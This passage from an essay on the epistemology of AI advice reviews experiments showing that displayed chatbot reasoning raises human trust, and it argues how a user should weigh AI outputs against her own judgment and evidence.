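Many chatbots display some of the reasoning they generate before answering. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this text makes a system look like a thinking expert and so encourages users to defer to it. They compare the result to preemption. Their argument is conceptual, but others have run experiments on the same question.

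Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants saw ratings of education and experience, decided whether to hire, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. After 20 candidates, they also received a personality rating, which counted for more than either education or experience. The experimenters told them that the AI did not have this rating.

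This is Lange's fourth exception, in which the user has a reason that the system did not consider. The participants used the extra rating. Among those who saw no reasoning, agreement with the AI fell from 88.7% to 77.3%, and accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. Among those who saw the AI's reasoning, agreement fell only to 81–82% and accuracy rose by 15–16 points, whether the reasoning was long or short.

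So visible reasoning led people to give the AI too much weight when they had more information than the AI. But it raised agreement with the AI by only about four points. The smaller rise in accuracy also overstates the harm, because the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, which left them less room to improve.

Agreement is not the same as discrimination, which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured directly. They showed high-school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Each person judged eight answers, of which four were right. There were 25 people in each group, and the groups saw different material beside the answer:

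| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Their conclusion fits the argument for the answer better, which raised acceptance of both. People told right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether they saw the full reasoning or the arguments for and against. Those who saw the arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the drop from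 54% to 47% may be due to chance, which alone could produce differences of up to about 14 points with only about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group.

Suppose the user in the running example has no answer of her own and judges the system's outputs about as well as the people in the top row, who saw only an answer. If an output looks right to her, the likelihood ratio is 60.4/54.2, or about 1.1, so her credence should rise from 90% to 91%. If it looks wrong, her credence should fall to 89%. Her impression is very weak evidence, and she should not overrule the system because of it.

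People may also judge an AI's reasoning by its answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers' trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. Someone who finds the reasoning sound because she agrees with the answer, and then treats it as further evidence for that answer, counts her own opinion twice.

### What might help people to update

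Feedback has the clearest support, since it changed behaviour in two of the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Other aids have helped less. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while visible inconsistencies and links to sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. Bo and colleagues tested several interventions the same year, which reduced over-reliance but, according to Palod and colleagues, did not make people better at relying on a model only when they should.

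Designers have also tried to make long reasoning easier to read. *ReTrace* (2025) compared two kinds of diagram with the raw text. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the text, 16 with one diagram and 17 with the other. The questions were so easy that no interface could have improved accuracy much.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight even after reading about its accuracy and looking at 50 example X-rays with its output beside them. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether longer training would help. Such training would probably have to teach people about overlap as well as accuracy, because a radiologist who learns only that the AI is good may follow it further in the wrong direction.

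### From an average to one person

These results are evidence against weighing AI advice by intuition. A user can avoid some of the mistakes by writing down her answer before she sees the output or any explanation, and then using fixed figures instead of an impression. If she knows her own record, the system's record and how often the two disagree, she needs only two figures in the running example, 97% when they agree and 69% when they don't. Writing the answer down is not enough by itself, because the hiring managers also decided before they saw the recommendation, and the displayed reasoning still swayed them when they made the second decision by judgement.

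If she has no record of her own, she will probably do better to adopt the credence that the system's record supports than to adjust it by impression, unless she has evidence that she knows the system lacked. The hiring managers weighed the personality rating imperfectly but still gained at least 15 points of accuracy from it. They would have lost all of that gain if they had always adopted the credence that the system's record supported.

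These results don't show that any particular person weighs AI advice badly. The radiologists differed widely around their average, and 48% of them became more accurate with the AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found in 2024 that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would gain, while Daniel Martin found in 2026 that people who judged their own accuracy better gained more.

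An experimental average is higher-order evidence for an individual, like the error rate of pilots at Aisha's altitude. It bears on how much she should trust her own weighing of an output. It applies to her until she has more specific evidence, such as a record of her past credences showing that she updates about as much as she should when an output contradicts her. Feeling careful is not enough, since the radiologists were professionals who presumably felt careful too.

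A hospital that must set one rule for all its doctors can reasonably replace their judgment with the AI's if most of them combine the two badly, even if a few would do better without the rule. A doctor deciding what to believe about a patient is choosing only for herself, and her colleagues' mistakes do not change what the evidence supports. In the radiologists' data, the ideal combination of their judgments and the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone.
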